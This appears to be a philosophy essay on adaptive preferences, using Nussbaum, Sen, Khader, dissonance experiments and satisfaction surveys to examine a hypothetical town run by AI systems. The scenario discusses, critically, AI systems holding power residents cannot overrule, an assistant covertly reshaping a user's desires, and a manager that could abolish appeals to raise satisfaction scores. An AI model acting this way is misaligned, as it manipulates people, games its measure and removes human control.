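Vasanti, a woman in Ahmedabad, had a husband who gambled, drank and beat her. He had a vasectomy to get a government cash payment, so they had no children. She stayed for years before returning to her own family, and later borrowed from the Self-Employed Women's Association, an organisation for poor working women, to repay the brothers who had helped her. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti had always found the abuse painful and bad, but had thought it part of a woman's lot and had not seen herself as having rights that her husband was violating.

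Jayamma carried bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala for more than forty years. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them to skilled jobs. At home, her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the family. Jayamma didn't protest, and Nussbaum reports that she didn't even spend energy getting upset, because she assumed nothing would change.

Nussbaum also describes a group of women in a dry region near Mahabubnagar, in what was then Andhra Pradesh. They were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy until a government programme began working with them. They then began demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A satisfaction survey might have recorded the programme as a failure, because it made the women more discontented.

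The Mahabubnagar women do not fit Elster's account well. His fox starts out wanting the grapes, but these women may never have wanted anything better than they had, because they had known nothing else. Sen's and Nussbaum's accounts easily cover such lifelong habits. Ruth's granddaughter, though far better fed, may likewise never have wanted self-government because she has never known it.

Nussbaum doesn't think adapting is bad in itself. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off for it. A person who hoped to be a great opera singer may also be right to settle for something else. So on Nussbaum's view, the trouble with Jayamma's acquiescence must lie partly in what Jayamma accepted, and to explain what was wrong with that, Nussbaum needs an account of what people should have.

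Jayamma's pay raises a separate issue. In his 1979 lecture, Sen observes that a woman can demand equal pay because she does the same work as the men, rather than because low pay makes her life worse. If he is right, the kiln owner could not answer Jayamma's claim by showing that she was perfectly happy, or even that her life was going perfectly well.

### Between taking desires as given and ignoring them

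In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) says that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She admits that her list conflicts with what many men have wanted for women and, more controversially, with what many women seem to have wanted for themselves.

In her book, Nussbaum takes a position between two extremes. Under one, which she calls subjective welfarism, governments treat all existing preferences as equally good and add them up. Jayamma's acceptance of her wages would then count as a reason not to change them. Under the other, which she calls Platonism, an argument about what is truly good settles everything, regardless of people's actual desires. Nussbaum thinks this disrespects people, since desire is itself an intelligent way of seeking what is good. A political order that nobody wanted would also be unlikely to last.

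Her own view is closer to the second extreme than to the first. She justifies the list mainly by an argument about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and informed desire supports it. If the list is right, well-informed people who deliberate as equals, without intimidation, should generally come to want what is on it. If they kept refusing some item, she would have reason to reconsider it. She thinks the record is encouraging, because women who gain these capabilities seldom want to lose them, and even those who go back to a traditional way of life don't usually ask the state to take away their vote.

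Nussbaum gives informed desire only a supporting role because somebody has to decide which conditions make a desire "informed". Equality and freedom from intimidation are moral ideas, so before anyone deliberates, a theorist who builds them into the procedure has already relied on a view about how people should live together.

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by making capability the political goal and leaving people to decide whether to use it. A government that ensures everyone can eat, for example, need not stop anyone from fasting. But she says this avoids the problem only "to some extent". Her list of capabilities includes practical reason, the ability to think critically about how to live, and she acknowledges that many people do little of this kind of thinking.

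### The list applied to the town

The list has ten items, and the table gives a verdict on the town for each.

| Capability | What it covers | The town |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age | Met |
| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter | Met |
| Bodily integrity | Safety from assault, freedom of movement, choice about having children | Safety met; the rest depends on what the systems permit |
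| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, art, religion | Probably met |
| Emotions | Love and attachment without crippling fear | Probably met |
| Practical reason | Forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it critically | In doubt |
| Affiliation | Living with others; having the social basis of self-respect | Company met; self-respect in doubt |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature | Met |
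| Play | Laughter and recreation | Met |
| Control over one's environment | Effective political participation; property and work on an equal basis with others | In doubt |

The systems' defenders would be pleased with most of the table. Few real towns do as well on the first two rows, and Vasanti and Jayamma would have gained a great deal from living in such a town. But Nussbaum holds that a society can't make up for a shortfall in one capability by supplying more of another, so clinics, however good, don't compensate for a lack of control.

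The town does worst on control, the capability to take part *effectively* in the political choices that govern one's life. Residents can complain, and the systems sometimes change a decision after a complaint, but people who can only ask are not participating very effectively. Suppose instead that the systems made all the same decisions, but the adults could overturn any of them by a vote and had never chosen to. Daily life would be the same, and the survey score would still be 8. Yet this second town might well meet Nussbaum's standard, which requires that people have the power but not that they use it.

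Practical reason is harder to judge. Tomas was free to think critically about running a bakery, and he had formed a good plan. The systems stopped him from carrying it out, but landlords and banks stop people too, and Nussbaum's threshold can't require that every plan succeed. Ines fares worse, although nobody refused her anything, because her assistant influenced her thinking about what she wanted, for reasons it never told her.

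The supporting test from informed desire gives a mixed result. The residents gained good health care when the systems took over, and hardly anyone would want the queues back, so health looks secure on the list. They also lost control, and many of them say they don't miss it. That would count against including control if they were deliberating as equals, free of hierarchy, but they live under a power that nobody can overrule. The test doesn't entirely rule out a result in favour of AI management, though a sceptic may suspect that Nussbaum has rigged it. People elsewhere who had lived under both arrangements and could choose freely between them might keep choosing AI management for generations, and her own method would then give a reason to reconsider the last row of the table.

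Nussbaum offers the list as the minimum that a decent society owes its members, not as a complete theory of what makes a life go well. The town's failure on control therefore supports the complaint that residents aren't getting something they are owed, but it doesn't show that Ruth is living badly.

### Whether deprived people prefer what they have

The philosopher Harriet Baber doubts that women like Vasanti and Jayamma have adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), she points out that choosing the best of a few options doesn't show that someone likes having only those options. Vasanti stayed with her husband when the alternative seemed to be destitution, and took a better alternative when one came along. Jayamma would have gained nothing by protesting and might have lost her job. On Baber's view, these women were badly off because they were not living as they would have preferred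 to live if they had had other options and known about them. A theory that identifies wellbeing with getting what one prefers can account for this without a list like Nussbaum's.

This seems right about Vasanti, who never thought that the beatings were good. Nussbaum's best reply is the example of the women near Mahabubnagar, who didn't think they were making the best of a raw deal because they didn't see that it was raw. Baber can account for them by asking what they would have preferred if they had known about clean water and nutrition. But then their informed preferences are what matter, and the contentment they expressed is no guide to those. Baber's disagreement with Nussbaum over theory does not remove Sen's doubt about evidence, and if anything strengthens it, because a person who accepts her life as the least bad one available may sound much like a person who loves it.

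Baber also argues that when people have acquired a taste for conditions that outsiders consider bad, they are typically better off getting what they now want. Ines is the clearest case in the town. She knows she could go to the coast but would rather have her beans, so the point about short menus doesn't apply to her. Baber's second claim implies that sending Ines to the coast wouldn't benefit her. It doesn't imply that the assistant benefited her by changing her wants, since she might have been just as happy, or happier, if it had left them alone.

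Serene Khader worries about how people are treated once their preferences are called adaptive. On Elster's account, an adaptive preference isn't autonomous, so an outsider who thinks a woman's preference is adaptive may feel free to overrule her. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) describes mistakes that such outsiders make, and Robeyns summarises three of them. The first is to mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, as when an aid worker decides that a woman lacks ambition when she can't get to the factory because no bus runs there. The second is to overlook a trade-off. A mother who eats less so that her son can stay at school may value her own health as much as anyone does. The third is to fail to recognise a good life when it takes an unfamiliar form.

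Ruth's brother could make all of these mistakes. He might think Ruth is resigned to having no vote, when she has weighed that against her husband's care at the clinic and decided the trade is worth it.

Khader's revised definition leaves autonomy out. As Robeyns reports it, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing, and if we don't think she would have formed it in better ones. A woman can hold such a preference while reasoning lucidly about her situation. Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague and minimal, because people from different cultures agree more about the basics. An outsider who suspects that a preference is adaptive is supposed to work with the people concerned to find out how it affects them and to look for a remedy. This partly answers the objection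 that whether a preference meets the third condition depends on who "we" are.

By this definition, Clara's preference for comfort is probably not adaptive. She is healthy, safe and well fed, and her preference conflicts with basic flourishing only if basic flourishing includes a say in how one is governed, which is among the things cultures agree on least. Someone who wants to criticise AI management may find the definition too narrow for that reason. But it was designed for people who go hungry or get beaten, and Clara's main deprivation is that she no longer attends meetings, so there is a case for not stretching the definition to cover her.

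### Whether the adaptation itself is what is wrong

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that adaptation doesn't explain what is wrong with a troubling preference. Nussbaum's examples help to show why someone might think so, because a critic can state the fault in each without mentioning adaptation: Jayamma's pay was unfair, the Mahabubnagar women lacked information about their health, and Vasanti's husband had no right to hit her. Children who give up the hope of flying have also adapted, and there is nothing wrong with them. Ines's preference isn't adaptive in the ordinary sense, but it is at least as worrying as Tomas's.

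Dorsey's argument is strong on the question of why a preference should lose its authority. But adaptation still matters to someone trying to learn from what people report, because it affects how often people with bad lives give contented answers. Suppose an outsider thinks a typical resident of some town is equally likely to have a good or a bad life, and that people with good lives answer 8 nine times out of ten. If people with bad lives answer 8 only one time in ten, hearing an 8 should raise her confidence that a resident's life is good from 50 to 90 per cent. If adaptation leads six in ten people with bad lives to answer 8, her confidence should rise only to 60 per cent. If it leads nine in ten to do so, her confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

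Ruth has what she always wanted, but her answer of 8 on the survey is weaker evidence if enough of her neighbours would have answered 8 whatever had happened to them. This is true even if nobody's preferences are defective. So Dorsey can be right that adaptation is not a moral fault, and Sen can still be right to distrust the survey.

### Good for her now, bad for her then

Rosa Terlazzo, in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for a person, depending on when in her life we assess it. She relies on the idea of a transformative experience, which changes what a person fundamentally cares about. After such a change, the things she has adapted to may benefit her more than the alternatives now could. But before the change, she might have had a better future open to her, in which she changed in some other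 way.

Clara's case fits this well. She now cares far more about comfort than about self-rule, so giving back her self-rule tomorrow and taking away the comfort would make her worse off, at least until her preferences changed again. But judged from the day before the takeover, keeping self-rule may have been better for her, since she still preferred it and five more years of it might have led her to value it more than ever. Both judgements can be correct because they compare different alternatives.

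They also matter for different decisions. The later perspective matters to someone thinking of dismantling the arrangement overnight, since people like Clara have built their lives around it. The earlier one matters when deciding whether to start such an arrangement, or how to bring up Ruth's granddaughter, who still has several possible lives ahead of her. A manager that had shaped people's desires could truthfully say that they would now be unhappy without it. On Terlazzo's view, that might be a good reason to make changes gently, but it doesn't justify the manager's shaping of those desires.

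Terlazzo claims that all the main theories of wellbeing can support this double verdict, even objective-list theories, which are supposed not to depend on what anyone wants. Goods on these lists, such as achievement and friendship, usually require some enthusiasm, so Clara may now achieve more in a choir she loves than on a committee that bores her.

### Whether satisfying an adapted desire is a benefit

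For a hedonist, satisfying a desire is never a benefit in itself. If Tomas enjoys his evenings off, the enjoyment is good for him, and it is just as good as if he had never wanted a bakery. The same is true of the hour Ines spends among her beans. A hedonist can still regret that the systems refused Tomas, but only on the ground that baking would have given him more pleasure. How he came by his present tastes matters to her only as a clue to what he might otherwise have enjoyed.

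The simple desire-satisfaction theory counts the benefit in full, which causes problems when preferences have been shaped. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. You wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, and somebody always supplies it at once. If every satisfied desire adds to a person's wellbeing, getting you addicted would be a kindness. Hardly anyone believes this, and Parfit suggests that a desire theorist should count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about large parts of it. You would probably prefer, on the whole, not to live as a well-supplied addict. This restriction helps less with Ines, because her assistant changed what she wanted from her life as a whole, and she now wants to be a person who stays and gardens.

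Informed-desire theories seem better able to exclude adapted desires, but more information won't always remove such a desire. Tomas has all the relevant facts. If he still doesn't want a bakery after thinking it over calmly, these theories count his new preference and imply that satisfying it benefits him. To exclude it, a theorist would have to ask what he would want if the shop were available, which is a question about different circumstances, not better information. Ines's desire is easier to exclude because she might lose it on learning what the assistant had been doing.

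On an objective list theory, satisfying an adapted desire benefits a person only if the thing desired is good. A life with good friends therefore benefits someone who has adapted to it, while a life of ignorance does not. Contentment might be one of the goods on the list, and the theory would then need weights to compare it with the residents' lack of control.

L. W. Sumner's theory gives the residents' own judgement much more weight. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he holds that a person's wellbeing consists in being happy with her life, provided that her happiness is authentic, meaning both informed and autonomous. To be autonomous, it must rest on standards that are not just the product of conditioning or oppression. Sumner added these conditions partly in response to Sen's contented poor. He treats people's reports as authoritative unless there is evidence that one of the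 conditions fails, so anyone who wants to reject an 8 needs such evidence and can't rely on finding the answer surprising.

On this view, Ruth's 8 remains valid. Tomas knows the facts, but if sour grapes produced his new standards, there is reason to question whether they are his own. If they are not, his report no longer settles how well his life is going, though it may still be going well. Ines lacks a fact about her own history, and Sumner's test is whether that fact would matter to her. To find out, someone would have to tell her and see how she then felt about her life. At present only the assistant can tell her, and it would also be the one helping her think it over.

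## Experiments on liking what one is left with

Nobody recorded how much Tomas wanted a bakery before the refusals, and nobody knows what he would want now if he had got his shop. A psychologist can avoid both problems on a small scale by asking people what they want, randomly choosing who will lose an option, and then asking everyone again. Psychologists have run experiments of roughly this kind since the 1950s, many of them to test the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict with each other or with what they have done, and they often relieve the discomfort by changing their minds. This closely resembles Elster's explanation of the fox.

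### Two posters with the same rating

Jack Brehm introduced the "free-choice" design in 1956. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the method, describes its three stages. Participants rate several items, such as posters, foods or music albums, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call this "spreading", and for decades they took it as evidence that people like a thing less once they have given it up.

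Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spreading would appear even if nobody's liking ever changed. They assumed only that ratings measure liking imperfectly and that people's choices depend at least partly on what they like.

Suppose Ruth likes one poster at 6 and another at 5, and this never changes. Each rating she gives is equally likely to be half a point too high or half a point too low. The psychologist wants a difficult choice, so she selects people who gave two posters the same rating. Ruth qualifies only if she gave both posters 5.5, which means she underrated the first and overrated the second. She then chooses the first because she likes it better. When she rates the posters again, her errors are still equally likely to go either way, so her ratings average 6 and 5.

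| | Ruth's actual liking | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster she chooses | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Poster she rejects | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

A psychologist who trusted the first ratings would report a spread of one point, though Ruth's taste has not changed. The same mistake could happen in the town. If the AI systems predict people's tastes more accurately than a questionnaire does, they might give Ruth the flat she prefers out of two she had rated equally. A year later she would rate hers above the other, and it would look as if she had come to like it more because it was hers.

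Chen and Risen also tested their argument by having some participants choose only after they had rated everything twice. The ratings still spread apart, and the choice can't have caused this because it came afterwards.

*When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, describes two kinds of reply. Sagarin and Skowronski answered that the objection treats choices as perfectly reliable signs of preference, and that it matters less the more random the choices are. If Ruth picked her favourite only three times in four, the false spread would average half a point, and if she tossed a coin it would disappear. Tali Sharot and colleagues replied with an experiment in which participants believed they were choosing between two options but were not, so the "choice" could reveal nothing about their tastes. The participants' ratings still shifted, and Risen and Chen accepted this kind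 of design as a valid answer to the problem.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) later combined 43 studies whose designs avoid the artefact, and found an average effect of about *d* = 0.4. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. At 0.4, the average member of the higher group scores above about two-thirds of the lower group. Brehm's effect therefore seems to be real, though the older studies probably exaggerated it. Sharot and colleagues reported in 2012 that choices between holiday destinations still influenced people's ratings two and a half to three years later, but only if they had made the choices themselves.

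That condition limits what the design can reveal about Tomas. The AI systems turned him down; he never chose between a bakery and something else he liked just as much.

### An essay in favour of higher fees

Dissonance theorists have traditionally thought that choice matters a great deal, and they tested this with a design called induced compliance. A student who opposes higher tuition fees writes a short essay in favour of them. Some students are told they are free to refuse, while others are just told to write it. A student who felt free to refuse has no excuse for what she wrote, so she should feel more conflict and come to support higher fees. If this is right, people under a power they can't refuse might adapt rather less than people who accepted it voluntarily.

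Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study that had found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40) with only ten people in each group. In most laboratories, the students had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier. A third group wrote about other matters a university committee might look into, so that they would have nothing to feel conflicted about.

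| Essay and instruction | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change from the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Other matters, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The students believed what they heard about being free to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions. The final opinions of the two groups who argued for the policy differed by only *d* = −0.03 (plausible range −0.10 to 0.04). Arguing for the policy did have a small effect (*d* = 0.26) compared with writing about something else.

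Dissonance might explain that small effect, because students who argued against their own opinion also reported more discomfort and conflict. But among those who had felt free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students ended up least favourable to the policy, and discomfort did not explain the difference between the groups. Perhaps the students who came to favour the policy remembered the essay as less unpleasant. Or perhaps people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for something find some of them persuasive, which Vaidis and colleagues couldn't rule out.

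They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether the design provides robust evidence for dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered critics of the study and also criticized dissonance research in general for its small samples and limited sharing of data and plans. Other psychologists asked for broader methods. One commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, discusses military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies, where people had far more at stake than in a five-minute essay.

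The replication weakens a popular explanation of sour grapes more than it weakens the claim that people come to like what they are stuck with. The students were not stuck with anything, since the committee was a cover story. Choice also had no effect, which removes a reason to think that people under compulsion would adapt less.

### Presidents and tuition bills

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) studied outcomes that people expected but had not chosen. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly by experts who had been right about the last four elections. The forecasts ranged from a 51 to 43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51 to 43 win for George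 W. Bush. People then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

Republicans liked the idea of a Bush presidency less when they thought he would lose, and they minded Gore less when they thought he would win. Democrats also cooled towards Gore as his chances fell, but their warming to Bush was weaker and not quite statistically significant. Kay and colleagues, like Elster, use "sour grapes" for thinking less of a prize one is unlikely to get, and they use "sweet lemons" for thinking better of a likely disappointment. People who belonged to neither party showed no clear sign of either effect.

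A forecast that many people will vote for someone might also work as a recommendation, so the researchers ran another experiment without that problem. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the likelihood of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. Students objected less to a very large rise when it seemed likelier, and were less keen on a very large cut when it seemed less likely. When the change was small, the forecast made no difference. Kay and colleagues infer that people adjust their preferences to what seems likely only when they care about the outcome. The students may also have guessed that a likely rise was a necessary one, but that wouldn't so easily explain why they were less keen on an unlikely cut.

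Students always rated cuts above rises, however likely a rise seemed. As a group they would pass Elster's test for reversed preferences, because their expectations had weakened their preference without reversing it. Clara's case is much more extreme.

### When there is no way out

Research on reactance, by contrast, suggests that people often want a thing more when somebody tries to take it from them. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) suggested that which way people respond depends on whether the restriction looks final.

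In one experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some read nothing else. Others also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those told it was certain favoured lower limits more, and those told it was probable favoured them less. The two effects were about equally large (standardised effects of 0.41 and −0.40) and appeared only among students who drove often.

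Laurin and colleagues tested whether a law just sounds better when it is certain to pass. They had 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. Compared with people who thought the ban applied to Indians, people who thought it applied to them cared less about using a phone at the wheel when the ban was certain, but more when officials might still vote it down. The second result was the same whether the chance of the ban being voted down was quite small or reasonable.

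Laurin explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that if she can do nothing about a restriction, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall", and she is better off giving up. But if she might overcome the restriction, wanting more strongly what it denies her will help her fight it.

These experiments are the closest to AI management, but although they support each other somewhat, they need further evidence. The groups had roughly 25 to 32 people, not much above the size that Vaidis and colleagues criticise in the older dissonance studies. Resistance to the speed limit that would only probably take effect was only marginally significant across all the students. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would accept every restriction that was certain to take effect, such as a government suddenly announcing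 that it will arrange all marriages from now on.

Attention probably matters as well as certainty. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. A resident whose systems omit some choices without drawing attention to the omission may never resist.

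### The first days of a new rule

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin reported three field studies, one of them preregistered. People in San Francisco rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days just after it took effect than just before. The same was true of people in Ontario when a ban on smoking in certain places began, and of Americans when Donald Trump became president in 2017. In each case, people had known about the change for some time before it happened.

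The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that Ontario smokers surveyed again after the ban began said they had spent less of their time smoking in the forbidden places than they had first reported. Smokers surveyed again just before the ban did not change their figures. The ban seems to have led people to remember having had less to lose. If Tomas does the same, he will understate how much he once wanted a bakery when asked today, and only a record made at the time could correct his answer.

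In the American study, Laurin surveyed people twice before the inauguration and once in the three days after it. Attitudes toward Trump improved whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, another article from the association, adds that even people who viewed his presidency negatively became at least slightly more positive. A president serves a fixed term, so people evidently can start making the best of a situation that isn't permanent.

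But people can make the best of an unwelcome change and still feel worse because of it. Stavrova, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, surveyed 623 Americans seven times, from three weeks before the election to sixteen weeks after it. Democrats reported lower wellbeing as the results came in. This doesn't contradict Laurin's finding, which concerned a different election and reactions to the inauguration rather than the result. But it does suggest that thinking slightly better of an unwelcome change is different from being content with one's life, which is what the town's survey measures.

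### Appeals that sometimes succeed

The town has both kinds of restriction. The AI systems' power is at least as final as the speed limit was, but any particular refusal might still be avoidable, since objections occasionally succeed. If the 2012 results hold there, residents will want a thing most while their objections are pending, and will accept going without it once the systems have rejected those objections for good. Telling Tomas not to bother with a fifth application may have been kind, but it was also the sort of message that would lead him to stop wanting a bakery.

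If people become more content with what they cannot change, a manager judged by satisfaction scores would have a reason to abolish appeals. Scores might rise after the last route of appeal closed, even though nobody's housing or work had improved. An outsider could look for this by comparing residents who think the arrangement is permanent with residents who think it will soon be reviewed. If the second group were much less satisfied, part of the first group's satisfaction would depend on there being no way out.

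Laurin's participants who saw a way out valued the restricted freedom more than did people who had read about no restriction. Residents waiting for a review might likewise want self-rule more than they would have if nobody had taken it away, so it would be a mistake to treat the second group's answers as what the residents really feel.

Nobody knows how much of the 8 this could explain. A driver who accepts a lower speed limit keeps her job, friends and vote, and the researchers measured her change of mind within minutes. The field studies followed people for longer, but they too concerned only single rules and one president. Small adjustments might add up over twenty years under AI management, or they might stop early because people can reconcile themselves to only so much. Psychologists have not randomly assigned people to a whole way of life, so the evidence on long-run adaptation has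 to come from surveys of people who live under lasting constraints.

### Failing the practice test

In most of these studies, researchers asked people what they thought of an option they had lost, but never gave it back. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent went further in *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020), which reports six experiments with 1,304 people in the United States and Norway. In most of them, people took a practice round of a cognitive test, and the researchers told a randomly chosen group that they had done badly. That group predicted that a future top score would make them less happy than the others predicted. But when the researchers gave everyone a top score on the actual test, both groups were equally happy.

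The people who had failed also played down how much their performance mattered to them and to their future, which Sjåstad and his co-authors interpret as self-protection. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. Two of the experiments were preregistered replications, so the finding looks fairly solid for this kind of setback.

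In Elster's terms, these people had changed a belief rather than a desire. They still liked success as much as anyone, but underestimated how much they would enjoy it. If Tomas is in the same position, his remark that bakers have no life is a wrong prediction, and he would enjoy the shop if he had it. But he has had years to settle into his opinion, whereas the people in the experiments had just failed a practice round and could still succeed.

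Offering the option back does not distinguish a lost taste from a bad forecast. Someone who wrongly expects no pleasure from running a bakery will turn it down, just as someone who has lost interest in baking would. To find out which was true of Tomas, the systems would have to persuade him to run the shop for a few months and then ask him again.

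## Surveys of satisfaction under lasting constraint

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, investigators surveyed the health of villagers near Calcutta. Widowers reported ill health far more often than widows did. Sen cited this result several times because he thought the widows were more likely to be used to feeling ill than to be healthier than the men. Lal and Seal (1949) probably published this survey as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*.

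The widowers may also have been older, or a widow may have seen no point in telling a stranger about her aches. She may also have understood the question differently. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) mentions a claim that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her own welfare, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing.

Sen therefore also used figures that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care. In the 1980s, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while India had only 93. This makes it hard to believe that Indian women were generally healthier than Indian men, although a national figure can't show how ill the widows near Calcutta were.

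### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

In *Health*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, Sen (2002) noted that rates of reported illness across Indian states were almost exactly the opposite of what life expectancy would suggest. Kerala had the highest life expectancy in India, about 74 years, and nearly all its young people could read. It also had by far the highest rate of reported illness, even among people of the same age. Bihar, where people died younger and had few schools or clinics, had one of the lowest rates.

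Sen adds in *Health* that Americans reported even more illness than Keralans when researchers compared them disease by disease. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would rank as the healthiest of the three places and the United States as the least healthy. Sen thinks schooling and access to doctors help people recognise their illnesses, while people without that help may mistake a treatable symptom for a normal part of life. Some of the difference could be real, since good clinics keep people with chronic diseases alive, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

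Sen makes an exception for pain, because no doctor can sensibly insist that a man who feels no pain is in pain. The town's survey question falls between pain and illness, because residents know how they feel but may know little about how else they could live.

Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested Sen's view on individuals in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* They reasoned that if deprivation stops people from noticing illness, Indians with no education should report less of it than educated Indians. They examined four measures from national surveys in 1995–96, 1998–99 and 2004: any reported illness, sickness in the last fifteen days, sickness in the last year, and poor overall health. On all four, people with no education reported worse health than the most educated. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should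 be less dismissive of what people report.

Sen and his critics can both be right, as two invented states show.

| | Report illness: no schooling | Report illness: educated | Share of people with no schooling | Report illness: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 5% | 80% | 17% |
| South | 40% | 25% | 20% | 28% |

Within each state, people without schooling report more illness. But people in the South, where most are educated, report more illness overall than people in the North. This could happen even if the North had far more disease, as long as everybody there, educated or not, lacked doctors to tell them what was wrong. Self-reports would then be a fair guide to who was worse off within a state but a terrible way to compare the health of different states.

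Two other Indian studies partly support Sen. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) compared older people's ratings of their own health with more objective signs of disability and illness, and found that the region a woman lived in generally affected how she perceived her health. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the reports substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so people who don't report it may never have had it measured, rather than having got used to being ill.

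The pattern that Subramanian and colleagues found has exceptions, even within Kerala. Larocque, Mohindra and colleagues (2007) found that the Paniya, one of the most deprived groups in the state, nevertheless tended to report good health. An exception in a group this small can easily go unnoticed in a national average.

For the town, this suggests trusting comparisons between neighbours more than comparisons with other places. If residents on one street answered 5 while everyone else answered 8, something would probably be wrong on that street. An average of 8 in the town and 7 in a nearby self-governing city would be much harder to interpret, because people in the city may expect more from their lives.

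### Following the same people for years

In a panel study, researchers question the same people year after year, so they can compare each person's satisfaction with her earlier answers. This is closer to what we would want to know about Tomas, but the researchers can't assign hardship at random the way a psychologist can assign a failed practice test.

*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) uses a panel of almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied with their lives when they were poor, and the deeper their poverty, the less satisfied they were. They showed little sign of getting used to it as a spell of poverty went on, so their answers to a satisfaction survey would not have made them look well off.

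*Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978) is a small study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. Twenty-nine people paralysed in accidents rated their present happiness at an average of 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, while a comparison group averaged 3.82. The only record of how happy the paralysed people had been before their accidents was their own recollection. Readers often took their rating as proof of adaptation because it was above the midpoint, and the study was one reason psychologists long believed that people recover from almost anything.

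In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas used German and British panels that had begun before people became disabled, so he did not have to rely on their memories. He followed 679 people in the German panel and 272 in the British one for several years before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the panel and the severity of the disability, and then recovered very little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more recovery in the British data. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), they estimated that people regained about 30 per cent of the lost satisfaction after a severe disability and about 50 per cent after a moderate one. Since both analyses used the same British panel, the disagreement must come largely from how they modelled recovery and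 whom they counted as disabled. Both found that adaptation was incomplete, but people can still be satisfied overall after a lasting drop, as many disabled people say they are.

In *Are One Man's Rags Another Man's Riches?* (2005), Tania Burchardt used ten years of income histories to examine whether people with the same income are equally satisfied with it if they reached it by different routes. People adapted to rising incomes but much less to falling ones. Those whose income had fallen were less satisfied than those who had been on the lower income all along.

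Burchardt's result partly supports both sides of the argument about adaptation. People who lose money go on minding, so their complaints remain useful evidence for years. But people who have never had more money mind less, even though their incomes are no higher. In the town, Clara may miss self-rule for a long time while Ruth's granddaughter never misses it, and average reported satisfaction would rise as the older residents died.

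People do seem to recover fully from some events. Andrew Clark, Ed Diener, Yannis Georgellis and Lucas examined twenty years of German data in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008). After divorce, widowhood or being laid off, people's satisfaction appeared to return eventually to about its earlier level. The happiness that came with marriage or the birth of a child also faded. But men, at least, showed little sign of adapting to unemployment.

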